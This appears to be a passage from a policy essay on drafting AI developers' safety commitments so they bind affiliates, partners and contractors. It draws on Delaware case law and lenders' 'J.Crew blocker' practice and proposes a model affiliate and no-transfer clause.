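In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Alliance Data Systems Corp. v. Blackstone Capital Partners V L.P.* (2009), however, Strine held that a party breaches a negative covenant (a promise not to act) only by doing something. If a partner drops its safety tests after receiving the weights, D has done nothing new, so under that rule it hasn't breached its promise. The commitment must therefore also require D to cut off the partner's access and supplies when that happens. Cutting them off works better for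 computers than for weights, because the partner may keep a copy of the weights.

It also matters who makes the promise. Skadden describes a Delaware case in which an investment fund, Dyal III, had promised not to transfer its stake in the investment firm Sixth Street without consent. The fund's owner, Neuberger Berman, then agreed to merge the division that managed the fund into another business. The court refused to block the merger because the fund itself wasn't transferring anything. Similarly, D would keep its promise even if its parent gave its own copy of the weights to another laboratory. To prevent this, the parent has to sign too, or D has to promise not to give the parent a copy.

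Lenders have tried to solve a similar problem. In 2016 the clothing company J.Crew moved valuable intellectual property to a subsidiary that its loan restrictions did not cover. King & Spalding's *How did they do it* explains that J.Crew relied on exceptions that did not limit which assets it could move or who could receive them. Conley and Marcus (2025) note in *Liability Management Transactions* that J.Crew received a licence to the property, so its existing business could keep using it. An AI developer could similarly transfer a model's weights to a partner and take a licence to keep selling the model.

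Lenders responded with "J.Crew blockers", which have two parts. The first stops the borrower from moving intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary, and the second stops it from removing the restrictions on a subsidiary that already has the property. *When half a defense is no defense at all* (Wertman, 2025) reports that in the first quarter of 2025, 24% of deals had the first part, 23% had the second, and only 12% had both. A safety commitment also needs both parts. If D can freely send weights to its affiliates, it can send them to a subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary. Requiring every recipient to sign, including affiliates, closes that loophole.

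Octus' *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers* lists other defects, including blockers that apply only if the transfer would have a "Material Adverse Effect". A safety commitment that stopped only transfers that "materially increase risk" would have the same defect, because D would judge its own transfer.

### A model clause

This clause combines an affiliate definition with the no-transfer promise. "The D group" means D, its founders, any parent that has signed, and the companies and funds they control. D promises that its affiliates will follow the safety terms, and the founders also sign, promising the same for companies they control.

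1. **Automatic threshold.** A company is an affiliate if the D group holds at least 50% of its votes or of its ownership interests.
2. **Rebuttable presumptions.** A company is an affiliate, unless D proves that the D group does not direct it, if the group:
   - holds at least 25% of the votes and nobody else holds as much;
   - holds at least a third of the total equity;
   - holds at least 5% of the votes and provides at least 10% of the company's revenue or expenses; or
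   - appoints the chief executive or runs the company under a contract.
3. **Residual control test.** A company is also an affiliate if the D group has the power, by any means, to direct its general policies or daily operations. A right to block an unsafe release does not count.
4. **Later companies.** These tests apply at the time of the work, to companies that exist now or later. A company that leaves the D group remains an affiliate for any covered model it began before leaving.
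5. **Activity test.** D will not let any company meet one of the four activity triggers until that company signs the safety terms. If the company breaks them, D will end its access and supplies within 30 days.
6. **Disclosure.** Every six months, and 30 days before any new transfer, D will give the reviewer a list of the D group's holdings, rights and side agreements in other AI companies, and of every company that meets an activity trigger.
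7. **Decision-maker.** A named reviewer will decide within 30 days whether a company is covered. Either side may then go to arbitration, and D may not begin a disputed transfer in the meantime.

The automatic threshold settles obvious cases without an argument, but it may require a joint venture to follow two owners' safety terms at once. D can avoid this by keeping its stake below the threshold, at 49%.

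The presumptions are meant to cover that 49% holding. The 25% presumption comes from the US arms-export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, which presume control at that level if nobody else has an equal or larger share. This condition is a simple way to account for how the other shares are spread, which the Fed left out of its tiers. D will sometimes have to prove that it lacks control, and may need a partner's accounts to do so. D could also avoid the 25% presumption, for example by holding 25% alongside a friendly investor with 26%.

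A reviewer could then apply the residual test to check whether D and the friendly investor run the company together. The wording on policies and operations also comes from the arms-export definition, and it is a little wider than Rule 405 because directing daily operations is enough to count as control. D can't always predict the result, so the reviewer should be able to rule on a planned deal in advance. Instructions D gives only in conversation will be hard to prove under any wording.

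The sentence on later companies removes the conflict between New York and Delaware. Adams, in *Reminder*, recommends stating the relevant time for this reason. The clause also keeps affiliates out of the definition of the parties. Adams on Contract Drafting warns that otherwise every mention of a party would also refer to a "swarm of affiliates". The drawback is that D may buy a laboratory that isn't ready to follow the safety terms, so the contract might allow 90 days for it to comply. D could still avoid this part by encouraging its staff to leave and found a company D doesn't own, although supplying that company with weights or computers would trigger the activity test.

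The activity test is likely to harm D the most, because some partners will refuse to sign and D may lose a good supplier or months of research. D might respond by spreading its computing among several related companies so that each stays below 10²⁵ operations, so the contract should apply the threshold to the total computing supplied to companies that work on the same model. No wording will cover know-how that researchers share in informal conversation.

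Disclosure gives the reviewer the facts that outsiders lack. D will worry about trade secrets, so it can give the list to the reviewer without publishing it. The easiest way to cheat is to leave something off the list. To deter this, the contract can require an executive to certify the list, and it can treat any partner D failed to disclose as an affiliate until D proves otherwise.

The reviewer costs money and can delay a deal by a month or more. The greater risk is that D chooses a reviewer who depends on it for work, so the other party should appoint the reviewer for a fixed term. An industry regulator might eventually do the job better. Lawfare describes proposals being considered inside the US executive branch for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer. If the contractor were a frontier developer, those rules would bind it without anyone having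 to show a link to D.

Three of the six companies are automatically affiliates under the clause: the joint venture, the new subsidiary and the founder's laboratory. The 19.9% partner and the 49% company are presumed to be affiliates, though D could probably rebut this for the 49% company. The 19.9% partner and the contractor have to sign before they receive anything.

### Would it cover too much?

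*Frontier AI Auditing* observes that any audit threshold trades off burdening companies that pose little risk against missing companies that pose more, and that people disagree about which error is worse. This clause involves the same trade-off and the same disagreement.

The definition leaves out most passive investors in D. A pension fund with 3% of D's shares, or even a venture fund with 30%, isn't in the D group unless it is a parent that has signed. D's own passive investments are more likely to be covered. If D holds 30% of a start-up, is its largest shareholder and has no contracts with it, D has to rebut a presumption, which requires some paperwork from D and none from the start-up.

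D's weights sit on its cloud supplier's computers, so a literal reading of "receives model weights" would require every cloud company that hosts them to sign. The contract should exempt a supplier that only stores or runs the weights for D and can't use them itself. A cloud company licensed to build its own products from the weights should not be exempt.

The compute trigger is a problem if the committed developer is a cloud company. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic, so if Google had made this commitment, it would have to stop supplying Anthropic, a competitor, until Anthropic signed Google's safety terms. To avoid this, the commitment could limit the trigger to cases where the developer charges less than the market price or gets rights in the resulting model. The trigger would still cover the contractor, because D will own the contractor's model.

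Ordinary customers don't meet any trigger when they use D's model over the internet, because the weights stay with D. A bank that runs a copy on its own servers does receive the weights, but it could sign a short version of the terms, promising not to train the model further or pass it on. Outside safety testers need a similar exemption, with conditions on security. If D publishes the weights, nobody can collect signatures, so the commitment's rules on releasing models have to cover publication.

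Conley and Marcus, who advise companies and private equity firms on loans, say that some J.Crew blockers have no such exemptions and restrict the transfer of any asset, which gets in the way of normal business. They recommend limiting the restriction to material intellectual property. Octus, however, rates protection with that limit "Bad" because it leaves out other valuable assets. For AI, the best compromise is probably a list of specific assets, such as weights, training code and unpublished methods, because a few items matter far more than the rest.

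### The case for a threshold alone

A developer might reasonably promise that every company in which it holds at least 50% of the votes will follow the commitment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value, and says that useful thresholds compromise between what ought to matter and what people can measure. Votes are easy to measure, and this test requires no reviewer, list of exemptions or theory of influence.

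A short promise is also easier to obtain. Lenders have money at stake and experienced lawyers, yet only 12% of the deals in Wertman's data had both halves of the J.Crew protection. Conley and Marcus report that a broader "Omni-Blocker", which would bar any transaction not offered proportionally to all lenders, appears in only a limited set of loans. A narrow commitment is better than none, and an AI developer could refuse to sign seven provisions.

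The one-sentence definition covers too little. The joint venture is the only one of the six companies it certainly covers, and under New York law it might not cover even a wholly owned subsidiary formed the day after signing. Including the phrase "now or later" and counting the founders' shares adds about ten words and extends the definition to the new subsidiary and the founder's laboratory.

The 19.9% partner and the contractor remain outside, and changing the percentage would not bring in the contractor. If the parties can agree on only one more provision, they should choose the no-transfer promise, because it covers both. With that promise in place, the presumptions and the residual control test would matter mainly for companies that D directs without sending them anything on the list, so those provisions are the first to give up in a negotiation.
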